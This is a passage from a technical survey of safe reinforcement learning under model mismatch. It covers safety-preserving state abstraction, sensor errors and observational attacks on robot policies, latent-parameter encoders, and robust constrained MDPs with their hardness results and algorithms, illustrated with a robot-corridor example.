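To test whether a mapping is cost-preserving, one would have to know the future cost of every relevant policy in the target, which is more or less what the designer is trying to find out. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, used a stricter condition that mentions no policies. Two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ may merge only if each action has the same immediate cost in both and leads to each group $g$ with the same probability:

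$$c(s_1,a)=c(s_2,a),\qquad \sum_{s'\in g}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in g}P(s'\mid s_2,a).$$

An engineer can check this condition against a model one step at a time. It also rules out merging the state that incurs a cost of 1 now with the one that incurs a cost of 1 later. For a policy that sees only the merged states, the condition preserves the whole distribution of costs, so limits on the probability of a cost carry over as well as limits on the average cost.

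Simão and colleagues give a procedure for choosing which variables to keep when a state consists of separate variables. It starts with the variables that directly determine the cost, adds every variable that influences those, and repeats until there are no more to add. In the corridor, cost depends on slipping, which depends on the route and the wetness of the floor. If a leaking pipe makes the floor wet, the model must include the state of the pipe, even though the pipe never touches the robot. The model can leave out the address on the robot's parcel.

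A policy that observes only the safety variables may earn less reward than one that observes the full state. In an example by Simão and colleagues, the agent reaches one of two situations, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and then picks action $a$ or $b$. In both situations, $a$ has a safety cost of 1 and $b$ has a cost of 0, so the safety model merges them. But $a$ earns a reward of 1 only in the common situation, and $b$ only in the rare one. If the expected cost is limited to 0.1, a policy that observes only the merged state takes $a$ with probability 0.1 and earns 0.18 on average. A policy that observes which situation it is in can take $a$ only in the common one, which raises the average reward to 0.20 at the same expected cost.

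The algorithm therefore uses the abstract model to check safety, while the policy observes the full state. It keeps a set of dynamics that fit the data so far, and computes both the full-state policy and a safe fallback that observes only the safety variables. In one version, the full-state policy runs only if its worst cost over the set is within the limit. A second version tightens the limit, recomputes the policy and tests it again until it passes, and uses the fallback if the limit becomes impossible to meet. In a small three-state problem and in the two-situation example, each averaged over 100 runs, all versions stayed within the limit during learning, but only the second reached the best possible reward. In a third problem, a walk along a cliff, no states could be merged because the cost depended on both coordinates. There, a comparison algorithm without the safety model exceeded the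 limit for hundreds of episodes.

All of this depends on a correct safety model, which Simão and colleagues assume an expert can supply. If the model is wrong, the fallback can exceed the safety budget, just as any policy trained in a simulator can.

### What a missing sensor costs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the episodes in the corridor are wet, with $p=0.12$, and half are dry, with $p=0.04$. The average is still 0.08. This time the policy may choose between the routes at random. The edge costs 1.2 when wet and 0.4 when dry, and the detour costs 0.3 when wet and 0.1 when dry. A blind policy, which can't see whether the floor is wet, can take the edge two times in three and use its whole budget of 0.6. A policy that can see this can always take the edge when the floor is dry and take it one time in three when the floor is wet.

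| Policy | Reward | Average cost | Cost when wet | Cost when dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, edge two times in three | 8.67 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sees wetness | 8.67 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Blind, edge one time in three | 7.33 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first two policies earn the same reward, and both meet the budget on average, but the blind one exceeds the budget by 50% whenever the floor is wet. To stay within the budget of 0.6 on wet days, a blind policy can take the edge only one time in three, which lowers its reward by 1.33 points.

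The difference matters even more after a transfer. If the target is wet in 80% of episodes instead of half, the first blind policy has an average cost of 0.78, while the policy that sees wetness has 0.56. The latter's cost is at most 0.6 on either floor, so no mix of wet and dry episodes can raise its average cost above the budget.

A mapping that deletes the wetness reading merges two states with different future costs. The merged state's slip probability is then a weighted average of 0.12 and 0.04. Equal weights give 0.08, which is correct only while half the episodes are wet.

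### When the sensor is wrong

Adding a sensor also adds a way for the policy to fail. If the wetness sensor jams and always reads "dry", the policy takes the edge every time. Its average cost rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which is worse than having no sensor. Its reward also rises, from 8.67 to 10, so an operator who watches only the reward would think the robot had improved.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains why that combination is typical. The best safe policy earns the most reward of any safe policy, so a policy that earns more must be unsafe. If false observations make an optimal policy earn more, they have therefore also pushed it over its cost budget. Liu and colleagues built two attacks on this basis. At each step, both pick a false observation within a small distance of the true one. One attack picks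 the observation that leads to the highest estimated future cost, and the other picks the one that leads to the highest estimated future reward.

They tried both attacks on policies trained with a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in six simulated tasks with cars, drones and four-legged robots. The table gives results for the reward-seeking attack. The last two columns are for policies trained under that attack.

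| Task | Cost, true observations | Cost under attack | Cost under attack after robust training | Reward lost through robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, straight run | 0.2 | 184 | 0.04 | 11% |
| Drone, straight run | 0 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, straight run | 1.3 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 89 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 20 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 81 | 3.0 | 34% |

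On the straight run, the car's reward rose from 561 to 625 under attack. Training with random sensor noise did not protect the car, and its cost under attack was still 184. An older attack, which tries to change the robot's actions as much as possible, lowered reward but was much less effective at raising cost, because the disrupted actions often kept the robot away from the dangerous areas.

These attacks are worst cases by design, because they use estimates of the policy's own future cost or reward. Ordinary sensor errors aren't chosen to do harm, but a biased or jammed sensor can still err in the same direction for a whole episode, unlike random noise.

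Liu and colleagues also bound the damage from a single false observation. Let $\rho$ be the largest allowed error in the observation, $L_\pi$ a limit on how fast the policy's action probabilities change with it, and $p_s$ the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from $s$. The rise in future cost is then at most

$$2L_\pi\rho\left(p_s\,c_{\max}+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

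A policy that ignores its observations has $L_\pi=0$, so altering those observations cannot change its actions. Liu and colleagues also interpret the term $p_s$ as a reason to avoid unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but the formula gives it little support for long tasks, because with $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the second term in the brackets is 99, while the first is at most 1.

Robust training gives the policy false observations throughout and updates the attack that generates them as the policy changes. In theory, a policy that meets its budget under the strongest cost-raising attack meets it under every error of that size. In practice, the attack comes from an approximate search that may miss the strongest one, and running the search at every step adds a lot of computation. *TCRL* (2026) instead trains a separate network to estimate the highest cost that bounded observation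 errors could cause, and applies the budget to that estimate.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports cost per step as well as total cost, because an attack can do more harm yet lower the total by ending an episode early. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) derives a guaranteed minimum for the expected utility of total reward, but not a maximum for cost.

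Training a policy to withstand false observations doesn't protect it against different dynamics. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) compared its method with the kind of training Liu and colleagues proposed. In a navigation task with a cost budget of 10, the policy trained this way had a cost of 9.8 in training but 24.1 in new environments, where its observations were accurate but different parameters changed the effects of its actions.

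### Inferring what no sensor measures

Often no sensor exists for the quantity that matters. Robots have no sensor that measures friction directly, and the simulated diabetes patients studied by Kwon and colleagues differed in traits that the policy couldn't observe. The policy can still learn about a hidden parameter from what happens after each action.

Han and Feng show why a policy should try to observe more than the current state. Suppose two environments look identical in some state, but one action is better by a margin $m$ in the first environment and another action is better by $m$ in the second. A policy that sees only the state must behave the same way in both, so in at least one of them it takes the wrong action at least half the time and loses at least $m/2$ on average. More training data can't remove this loss. The same argument applies to safety when the safe action differs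 between the environments.

Their remedy is an encoder, a network that estimates the hidden conditions from recorded steps. From each step (state, action, next state, reward and cost), the encoder makes a rough estimate expressed as a bell curve. It multiplies these curves together to get the overall estimate $z$, so the order of the steps doesn't matter and $z$ becomes more precise as steps accumulate. The policy receives $z$ along with the state. Both the encoder and the policy train with domain randomisation.

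Early in deployment the estimate is poor. If $e_N$ is the average error in $z$ after $N$ real steps, and $L_z$ limits how fast the expected cost changes with $z$, Han and Feng's bound on the cost in the target is

$$C_{P^*}(\pi)\le d+L_z\,e_N.$$

To make up for the extra term, their policy starts cautiously. It predicts a distribution of future costs for each action, and at first it evaluates actions by the high-cost end of that distribution. As $e_N$ falls, it uses more of the distribution and becomes less cautious. The constraint holds if the caution lowers the cost by at least $L_z e_N$.

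Han and Feng describe deployment under this scheme as provably safe, but the proof depends on several conditions. The real environment must fall within the range of the training simulators, and the policy must already be safe in those simulators. The theorem guarantees a suitable level of caution only after a minimum number of real steps, so it may not cover the first ones. The designer also has to estimate $L_z$, $e_N$ and the effect of caution in simulation, even though the gap exists because simulation differs from the real environment.

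The adaptive policy still stayed within its cost budget in the new environments on both tasks. In the navigation task, where the budget was 10, its cost was 8.9, against 35.9 for ordinary domain randomisation. The method by As and colleagues, which penalises mismatch, had a cost of 11.2 and earned slightly less reward. In a driving task with a budget of 20, the adaptive policy's cost was 16.8, against 21.6 for domain randomisation and 18.5 for the method by As and colleagues. When Han and Feng removed the cautious start in the navigation task, the cost began above the budget and fell below it only as the estimate improved. Both deployments were simulated, in 64 environments outside the training conditions, so no experiment has yet tested the encoder on a real machine.

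Safe behaviour can also reveal little about the environment. Suppose the corridor's floor is equally likely to stay wet or dry for a whole day, and the robot starts each day on the detour, where it slips with probability 0.03 per step if the floor is wet and 0.01 if it is dry. One crossing without a slip lowers the probability that the floor is wet only from 50% to 45%, and ten lower it to about 11%. A single crossing of the edge without a slip would lower it to 30%, but crossing the edge on a wet floor has an expected cost of 1.2, twice the budget.

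Ten crossings are acceptable if the floor stays the same all day. Han and Feng assume that the hidden conditions are fixed during deployment, and they leave a sudden change from dry to icy pavement to future work. Their encoder pools all the steps it receives, so after such a change, a long record from the dry road would still indicate a dry road.

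## Holding the constraint for every dynamics in a set

An encoder needs data from the target before it can estimate the conditions there. A designer without such data can instead require the policy to be safe for every member of an uncertainty set $U$. Researchers call the resulting problem a robust constrained MDP. It is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in U} J_P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in U} C_P(\pi)\le d.$$

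The policy must stay within its cost budget under the member of $U$ that is worst for cost. Among the policies that do, the best one has the highest worst-case reward over $U$. If the target's dynamics belong to $U$, the policy stays within the budget there from the first run. An engineer may prefer to maximise reward in the simulator and apply the worst case only to cost, but most of the difficulties remain.

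### Choosing the set

The simplest uncertainty set is a short list of simulators, such as five that model the same robot with different motors. A designer can also give a range for a physical parameter, such as a slip probability $p$ between 0.03 and 0.08, or an interval for each transition probability.

Theoretical papers mostly use a ball, which contains every distribution over next states within some distance of the simulator's prediction. The distance may be total variation or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. In a contamination set, the next state follows the simulator with probability $1-\beta$, and with probability $\beta$ it may be any state.

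The choice of distance affects which dangers the set includes. The KL divergence from the simulator is infinite for any dynamics that can produce an event impossible in the simulator. If the simulated floor never gives way, a KL ball of any finite size excludes dynamics in which it can. Contamination and total variation sets include such dynamics, but they also include ones in which the robot suddenly jumps to the most dangerous place in the building.

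### An independent worst case in every state

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for an arbitrary set of dynamics, even approximating a policy's worst-case cost is NP-hard. No known method therefore stays fast as the problem grows, and most researchers believe none exists.

The usual remedy is to assume that the set $U$ is rectangular. This means that each state-action pair has its own set $U_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions, and any combination of choices from these sets belongs to $U$. The worst case for the whole run then splits into many small problems, each of which is to find the worst distribution for one state-action pair.

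A rectangular set can make the policy more cautious than it needs to be. Suppose the corridor's edge route has the drop on its left for five steps and on its right for the other five, and the whole floor tilts to one unknown side. The robot slips with probability 0.08 where the floor tilts towards the drop and 0.03 where it tilts away. Whichever way the floor tilts, the route's expected cost is $5\times0.08+5\times0.03=0.55$, which is within the budget of 0.6. But a rectangular set that gives each step its own range from 0.03 to 0.08 also includes a floor that tilts towards the drop at every step. The expected cost there is $10\times0.08=0.8$, which exceeds the budget, so the robot has to give up reward to avoid the edge route even though no such floor can exist.

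A looser assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose the dynamics separately for each state, but not for each action within a state. An example by Kitamura and colleagues amounts to a room with two doors, each leading either back into the room or into a trap with a cost of 1 per step forever. If the opponent can choose separately for each action, both doors may lead to the trap, and every policy has a worst-case discounted cost of 9 at $\gamma=0.9$. Under s-rectangularity, the set of dynamics can be restricted so that exactly one door leads to the trap. Picking a door at random each time then lowers the worst-case cost to 8.18, while always using the same door leaves it at 9.

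A robot with a memory could do better still by continuing to use the first door it got through safely, which would make its expected cost 4.5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, shows that memory isn't needed if the set is s-rectangular, convex and compact, because some policy that depends only on the current state is then optimal. In a convex set, every mixture of two members is also a member. Here the mixtures include a pair of doors that each lead to the trap half the time, and getting through one of them once wouldn't help the robot predict its next attempt.

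Another variant, r-rectangularity, builds all the transitions from a few shared distributions and lets only those vary independently. This suits cases where many states share a cause of error. Dynamic programming works out values backwards from later states to earlier ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also shows that rectangularity is, in a sense the paper defines, the weakest assumption under which this method can find an optimal policy.

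### The robust Bellman equation

For a rectangular set, the worst-case future cost $V(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[c(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\,\in\, U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Without the maximum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation for future cost. An algorithm starts from any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new guess and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

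An example is one update for a state with one action, no immediate cost and $\gamma=0.9$. The next state can be dry floor, wet floor or a ledge, whose future costs are currently estimated at 0, 1 and 5. In the simulator, their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Set around the simulator | Worst-case probabilities | Updated future cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.63 |
| Contamination, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.63, 0.18, 0.19 | 1.02 |
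| Total variation of at most 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.08 |

The total variation opponent moves 0.1 of probability from the next state with the lowest cost to the one with the highest. The contamination opponent has to take it from all three states in proportion to their probabilities, which raises the expected cost slightly less. The worst distribution can change from round to round as the estimates change.

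*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) defines the worst case over dynamics that may change at every step. For a fixed policy and a rectangular set, allowing these changes doesn't make the worst case any worse, because the same dynamics are worst at every step. The cost limit therefore also holds for a target whose dynamics drift, as long as they stay inside $U$.

The shape of the set affects how hard the calculation is. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) proves that policy iteration, a standard algorithm, runs fast on balls that limit the sum of the changes in probability and on balls that limit the largest single change. It proves hardness results for some balls defined by other powers of the changes, even though those sets are also rectangular.

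### The corridor with an uncertain floor

Let $p$ in the corridor lie anywhere between 0.03 and 0.08, and let the robot choose its route at random at the start of each run. The robust Bellman equation adds 0.08 for each remaining step on the edge and 0.02 for each on the detour, so their worst-case costs are 0.8 and 0.2. If the robot takes the edge in a share $q$ of its runs, it must satisfy

$$0.8\,q+0.2\,(1-q)\le 0.6,$$

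so $q$ can be at most two-thirds. The reward falls from 10 in the simulator to 8.67. The lower end of the range plays no part, because the slipperiest floor is the worst for both routes.

Changing the upper end of the range shows how much reward a wider set costs.

| Highest $p$ in $U$ | Largest share of runs on the edge | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | All | 10 |
| 0.08 | Two-thirds | 8.67 |
| 0.12 | One-third | 7.33 |
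| 0.24 | None | 6 |
| Above 0.24 | No policy is safe | – |

This corridor is unusually easy because one floor is worst for everything. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary CMDP with $p=0.08$, which the Lagrangian method can handle.

### When reward and cost have different worst cases

Suppose the floor also affects the robot's speed. On a slick floor ($p=0.08$), the robot finishes the edge route quickly and earns a reward of 10. On a rough floor ($p=0.03$), it is slower and earns 9. The worst-case reward is 9 and the worst-case cost is 0.8, but no single floor produces both.

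Under one set of dynamics, $J_P(\pi)-\lambda C_P(\pi)$ is the expected total of a single signal, $r-\lambda c$, which any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can maximise. The Lagrangian method relies on this. The edge route scores $10-0.8\lambda$ on the slick floor and $9-0.3\lambda$ on the rough one, but its robust score, $9-0.8\lambda$, combines the rough floor's reward with the slick floor's cost, so it is not the expected total of $r-\lambda c$ on either floor. The same problem arises if the designer takes reward from the simulator and cost from the worst case.

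The method also relies on strong duality, which means solving the Lagrangian problem with the best multiplier gives the same value as solving the original one. The proof for ordinary CMDPs uses visitation measures. Any weighted average of two policies' visitation measures is the visitation measure of some policy, and reward and cost are both linear in the visitation measure. In the robust problem, however, each policy has its own worst-case dynamics. Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which the average of two worst-case visitation measures is not the worst-case visitation measure of any policy, so the usual proof fails. Strong duality may still hold in some robust problems, but we can't assume it.

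*Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem with policy gradient methods, which improve a policy through many small changes. Training can get stuck even when the best Lagrange multiplier (the weight on the constraint) leads to the right answer. In the paper's example with two possible dynamics, a policy always takes action 2, although always taking action 1 would score better. Moving slightly towards action 1 improves the objective under its worst-case dynamics but worsens the constraint under the other dynamics by at least as much. The two gradients cancel and training stops. The resulting policy can be worse than the best one by at least $3\gamma/(16(1-\gamma))$, which is about 1.7 at $\gamma=0.9$, where each total cost lies between 0 and 10.

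Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) showed in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* that a policy may also need to remember how much cost it has already incurred. In an invented example, a robot makes a delivery in two stages, and its total cost must not exceed a budget of 1. Depending on the floor, the first stage is either fast and rough, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or slow and smooth, with no reward or cost. In the second stage, the robot can choose to collect a reward of 1 at a cost of 1. A robot without memory has to allow for a rough first stage, so it never takes the second reward and ends with nothing if the first stage was smooth. A robot that knows its remaining budget takes the second reward only after a smooth first stage, so its total reward and total cost are both 1 in either case.

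Here the dynamics are uncertain for only one action in one state, so the uncertainty set is rectangular. Ganguly and Ghosh solve the problem by adding the remaining budget to the state.

### Searching for the highest reward that is still safe

To avoid adding gradients that conflict, Kitamura and colleagues (in the 2024 paper) rewrote the problem in what mathematicians call epigraph form. Pick a target reward $y$ and ask whether any policy can guarantee it within the budget. In the notation used here, where reward is maximised, a policy's larger shortfall is

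$$F_y(\pi)=\max\Big\{\,y-\min_{P\in U}J_P(\pi),\;\;\max_{P\in U}C_P(\pi)-d\,\Big\}.$$

If some policy has $F_y(\pi)\le 0$, the target $y$ is achievable, and the search can move to a higher target. Otherwise, it moves to a lower one.

In the corridor with $p$ up to 0.08, the answer must lie between 6 and 10. A target of 8 requires the edge in half of the runs and has a worst-case cost of 0.5, which is within the budget. A target of 9 requires it in three-quarters of the runs and has a worst-case cost of 0.65, which exceeds the budget. Next, 8.5 succeeds and 8.75 fails, and the search converges to 8.67.

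Each test halves the range that remains. If every worst-case value is accurate to $\varepsilon_{\text{est}}$ and every minimisation of $F_y$ to $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, then after $K$ tests both the loss in the objective and the violation of the constraint are at most

$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})+\frac{2^{-K}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the last term falls below 0.01 after 14 tests. Nearly all the computation therefore goes into minimising $F_y$ rather than into the search itself.

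For that step, Kitamura and colleagues used a policy gradient that follows only the larger of the two shortfalls, so it never adds their gradients. They claimed that this always reaches the minimum, and that the whole algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ worst-case evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. They have since added an erratum stating that this result is wrong.

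The error is in how the proof handles ties between worst cases. When two are equally bad, one may give a step of $+1$ and the other a step of $-1$. Either step would move the policy, but their average is zero, and the proof treated taking one step as equivalent to taking the average. Ties are hard to avoid here because the best policy often uses its whole budget while just reaching the target reward.

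The 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues gives an example in which gradient descent gets stuck even without a constraint. The example has two possible dynamics that are mirror images of each other. Always taking action 1 has a worst-case cost of 0.1, while always taking action 2 has a worst-case cost of 0.505. If training starts from the policy that always takes action 2, a small change to the policy in one state lowers the cost under one of the dynamics but raises it by more under the other. The next step undoes the change, so the policy stays close to where it started for as long as training runs.

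Kitamura and colleagues proved that finding a near-optimal policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard even with a rectangular set, and so is determining whether any safe policy exists. This means no algorithm can solve all such problems quickly unless P = NP. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, into a control problem. The goal in 3-SAT is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause, a list of three conditions, has at least one condition that holds. In the control problem, each variable becomes a state in which the policy chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a separate safety constraint. A policy that meets all the constraints would therefore give a solution to the puzzle.

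The number of constraints therefore grows with the size of the puzzle, and the proof doesn't cover a robot with a single safety budget. For such a robot, one can still quickly check whether a safe policy exists by ignoring the reward, using the robust Bellman equation to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and comparing that cost with $d$.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reached similar conclusions for a related class of robust problems without safety constraints. It found that choosing the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, and that a search over randomized policies can get stuck at a poor local optimum.

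The 2026 paper also gives two conditions that are each enough for gradient descent to work. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case dynamics. The second is that one of the worst cases gives the highest future cost for every state and action. Unconstrained problems with sa-rectangular sets, which define the possible dynamics separately for each state and action, satisfy the second condition. A constrained problem generally satisfies neither when reward and cost have different worst cases and their shortfalls are equal.

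The hardness results concern worst-case problems, but the 2024 algorithm did well on random ones. Kitamura and colleagues tested it on random problems with five constraints, averaging over ten runs. It quickly found policies that met all the constraints, both for a set of five random dynamics and for a KL ball. The Lagrangian method they compared it with found no safe policy for the KL ball.

*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) points out that noisy estimates can make the search fail, because a single wrong test discards the half of the range that contains the answer.

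### Algorithms that update the policy and the worst case together

Before the epigraph method, Wang and colleagues adapted the Lagrangian method. Their algorithm sets the multiplier $\lambda$ using the worst-case cost and improves the policy using the true gradients of worst-case reward and worst-case cost. Earlier methods computed the worst case but updated the policy as if the worst-case dynamics would stay the same, though they generally change with the policy.

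The algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates to get close to a stationary point, where no small change to the policy helps. The policy there exceeds its constraint by at most $2\varepsilon$ if the Lagrange multiplier has not hit its upper limit. The guarantee is more about safety than reward, because a stationary point can be far from the best policy, as the example of cancelling gradients shows. In the paper's tests, with contamination levels of 0.2 and 0.3, the new algorithm and the earlier kind of robust method both met the worst-case constraint, but the new algorithm earned more reward. The ordinary Lagrangian method violated the constraint.

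One can also treat the Lagrangian as a game between a player who picks the policy and another who sets the Lagrange multiplier, and return the average of all the policies played. Zhang and colleagues published such a method in 2024. However, averaging the action probabilities in each state doesn't average the costs, because the action taken in one state affects which states come next. In tests by Kitamura and colleagues, averaged Lagrangian policies failed to meet the constraints for the set of five dynamics.

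A robot avoids this problem if it picks one of the stored policies at random before each run and uses it throughout. Its worst-case cost is then at most the average of the policies' individual worst-case costs. But this requires storing every policy, which takes a lot of space when each one is a large neural network.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), an algorithm designed to keep every policy produced during training nearly safe, as well as the final one. Each update has two steps. RCPO first estimates which dynamics are worst for the current policy's reward and looks for a better policy within an average KL divergence of $\kappa$. It then estimates which dynamics are worst for the constraint and moves to the closest policy that satisfies an approximation of the constraint.

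If the current policy is safe, their theorem limits how far the next one can break the constraint. The main term in the limit is

$$\frac{3M\sqrt{|A|}}{(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{2}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $M\ge1$ measures how much the policy's visits to states can vary across $U$. With two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $M=1$ and $\kappa=0.001$, the term is about 95, although the total can't exceed 10. To bring it down to 0.1, $\kappa$ would have to be about a billionth. The theorem shows that small enough steps are safe, but steps that small would make training impractically slow. The companion result on "reward improvement" is also weaker than its name, because it only limits how much reward an update can lose.

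In practice, RCPO did much better than its theorem guarantees. It met the constraint throughout training on a gambling problem and a small frozen-lake problem, while a comparison method that ignored model error violated it on both. On a third problem, a chain of states, all the methods met the constraint. RCPO has to train in a simulator because it runs each policy under dynamics chosen to be bad for that policy. Keeping the policy nearly safe at every update is therefore useful mainly to a designer who wants to stop training early.

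| Algorithm | Main assumptions | Result proved | Problems tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust primal-dual, Wang and colleagues | Rectangular set; some policy meets the constraint with a margin; smooth gradients | Approaches a stationary point in about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ updates | Random finite problems, an 8-by-8 frozen lake, a taxi on a 5-by-5 map |
| Epigraph search, Kitamura and colleagues | A safe policy exists; worst-case values and gradients can be computed | Near-optimal if each minimisation succeeds; overall iteration guarantee withdrawn | Random finite problems with five constraints |
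| RCPO, Sun and colleagues | Rectangular set; worst-case dynamics can be estimated accurately | Limit on violation after each update | A gambler with up to 16 units, a 40-state chain, a 4-by-4 frozen lake, one simulated task with neural networks |

Except for that last task, these problems are tiny by robotics standards. In the neural-network task, a simulated agent collects fruit. When Sun and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the environment, the trained RCPO policy satisfied its constraint and earned more reward than the policies it was compared with. Adding Gaussian noise does not search for the worst case, so the test gives little evidence about how the policy would perform in the rest of $U$.

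Several methods from 2025 do without a Lagrange multiplier on cost. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on CRPO, which doesn't need one. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm* extends the theory to constraints on the long-run average cost per step and claims the first guarantee for that setting. But the 2026 hardness proof applies to the general problem that Ma and colleagues studied. Unless the whole class of hard problems used in that proof can be solved quickly, a fast algorithm with a guarantee of near-optimality must restrict the number of constraints or make further assumptions.

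Ganguly and Ghosh count samples instead of updates. They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action on request. For an episode of $H$ steps, their algorithm exceeds the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$ after a number of draws on the order of

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^5}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states, ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 million draws. Doubling the length of the episode multiplies the number by 32. A fast simulator could manage this for a small problem, but nobody could collect that much data from a real robot.

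### If the target is outside the set

None of these guarantees applies if the real dynamics are outside $U$. If the real floor has $p=0.12$, the policy designed for $p=0.08$ has an expected cost of 0.9, which is 50% over the budget. Enlarging $U$ doesn't always help, because no $U$ covers a motor that responds late unless the state includes the recent actions.

Defenders of the approach reply that one can estimate $U$ from data. Sun and colleagues cite work on pest management by Siddique and colleagues (2019) as an example of how to construct a set. The simplest way is to use confidence intervals. In its earlier record of 1,000 real steps on the detour, the robot slipped 20 times. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the slip probability of about 0.012 to 0.031, so if the edge is four times as slippery, $p$ is between 0.049 and 0.123. The robot may then take the edge in at most 32% of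 its runs, for a reward of about 7.3. More data would narrow the interval and recover some of the reward lost to caution. With ten times as many steps and the same slip rate, the robot could take the edge in 54% of its runs and earn about 8.2.

However, the reply gives up zero-shot transfer. If each of 100 state-action pairs has its own 95% interval, about five intervals will miss the true value. For all of them to hold at once, each has to be much wider. States that the safe policy never visited have no records, so their intervals either cover every possible value or rest on an assumption, such as the factor of four between the detour and the edge.

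An estimated set also gives no information about later changes in the environment, such as how the floor will differ next winter. Still, a designer who writes down $U$ specifies exactly which conditions the safety claim covers, and an engineer can check measurements from the target environment against $U$.

### If no policy is safe for the whole set

In the corridor, no policy meets the budget once $U$ contains a $p$ above 0.24, because even the detour then has a cost above 0.6. Most of the theory excludes this case. Kitamura and colleagues assume that a safe policy exists, and Wang and colleagues assume that one exists with some margin $\zeta$. Their upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier is $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, which grows without bound as the margin shrinks. A higher limit means more updates, so training can become very slow even while a safe policy still exists.

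If no policy is safe, an ordinary Lagrangian learner keeps raising the constraint's multiplier and never converges. The epigraph search instead lowers its target until only the constraint matters. If the minimisation works, the search returns the policy with the smallest worst-case violation. In a corridor with $p$ up to 0.3, that policy is the detour, which has a worst-case cost of 0.75.

The designer then has to change the problem. Collecting more data may justify a smaller set. Replacing a rectangular set with one that links the errors may remove impossible combinations, but it makes the computation harder. Adding an action can also help, such as stopping to call for help at no safety cost, though the robot may then deliver few parcels. Deleting the worst members of $U$ also makes the problem solvable, but the policy then has no safety guarantee on the floors those members describe.

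## Training against disturbances when the worst case cannot be computed

The robust Bellman equation requires the worst distribution over next states for every state and action. On a small grid, a program can list the next states and solve for that distribution. A walking robot's state has many continuous variables, so a program cannot list every next state, and a neural network can only estimate the future cost. Deep reinforcement-learning methods therefore replace the exact worst case with a disturbance during training. They differ in what they disturb, how they choose the disturbance and what kind of simulator they require.

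### The first robust constrained methods

Russel and colleagues' robust constrained policy gradient (2020) still relies on a list of next states. According to *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023), the method sorts these states by estimated reward or estimated cost, then moves as much probability towards the worst ones as the uncertainty set allows.

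R3C, which Mankowitz and colleagues published in the same year, needs no list. It runs several simulators with different physical parameters for one step from the current state, then trains on the worst future reward and the worst future cost among the results. This works for continuous control, but it needs a simulator that can start in any state and has adjustable parameters. The number of simulators also has to stay small, for example four, and a policy that is safe in all of them may be unsafe under other parameters.

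### An adversary that learns the dynamics

Bossens found three faults in the sorted-list method. It protects either reward or cost, but not the combination that a Lagrangian learner maximises. It also trains the policy on the hardest dynamics from the first episode. Finally, if the estimate for one state is wrong, the method can abruptly shift probability to that state from everywhere at once.

Bossens instead trains a second neural network, the adversary, to output the probabilities of the next state. It starts as a copy of the simulator's dynamics, and each update changes the probabilities a little to lower $J_P(\pi)-\lambda C_P(\pi)$ for the current policy. A second multiplier penalises the adversary for leaving the uncertainty set. Bossens computes this part of the update on randomly chosen states and actions, because if the penalty counted only the states in the adversary's own runs,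 the adversary could steer those runs towards states where its probabilities stayed within the set.

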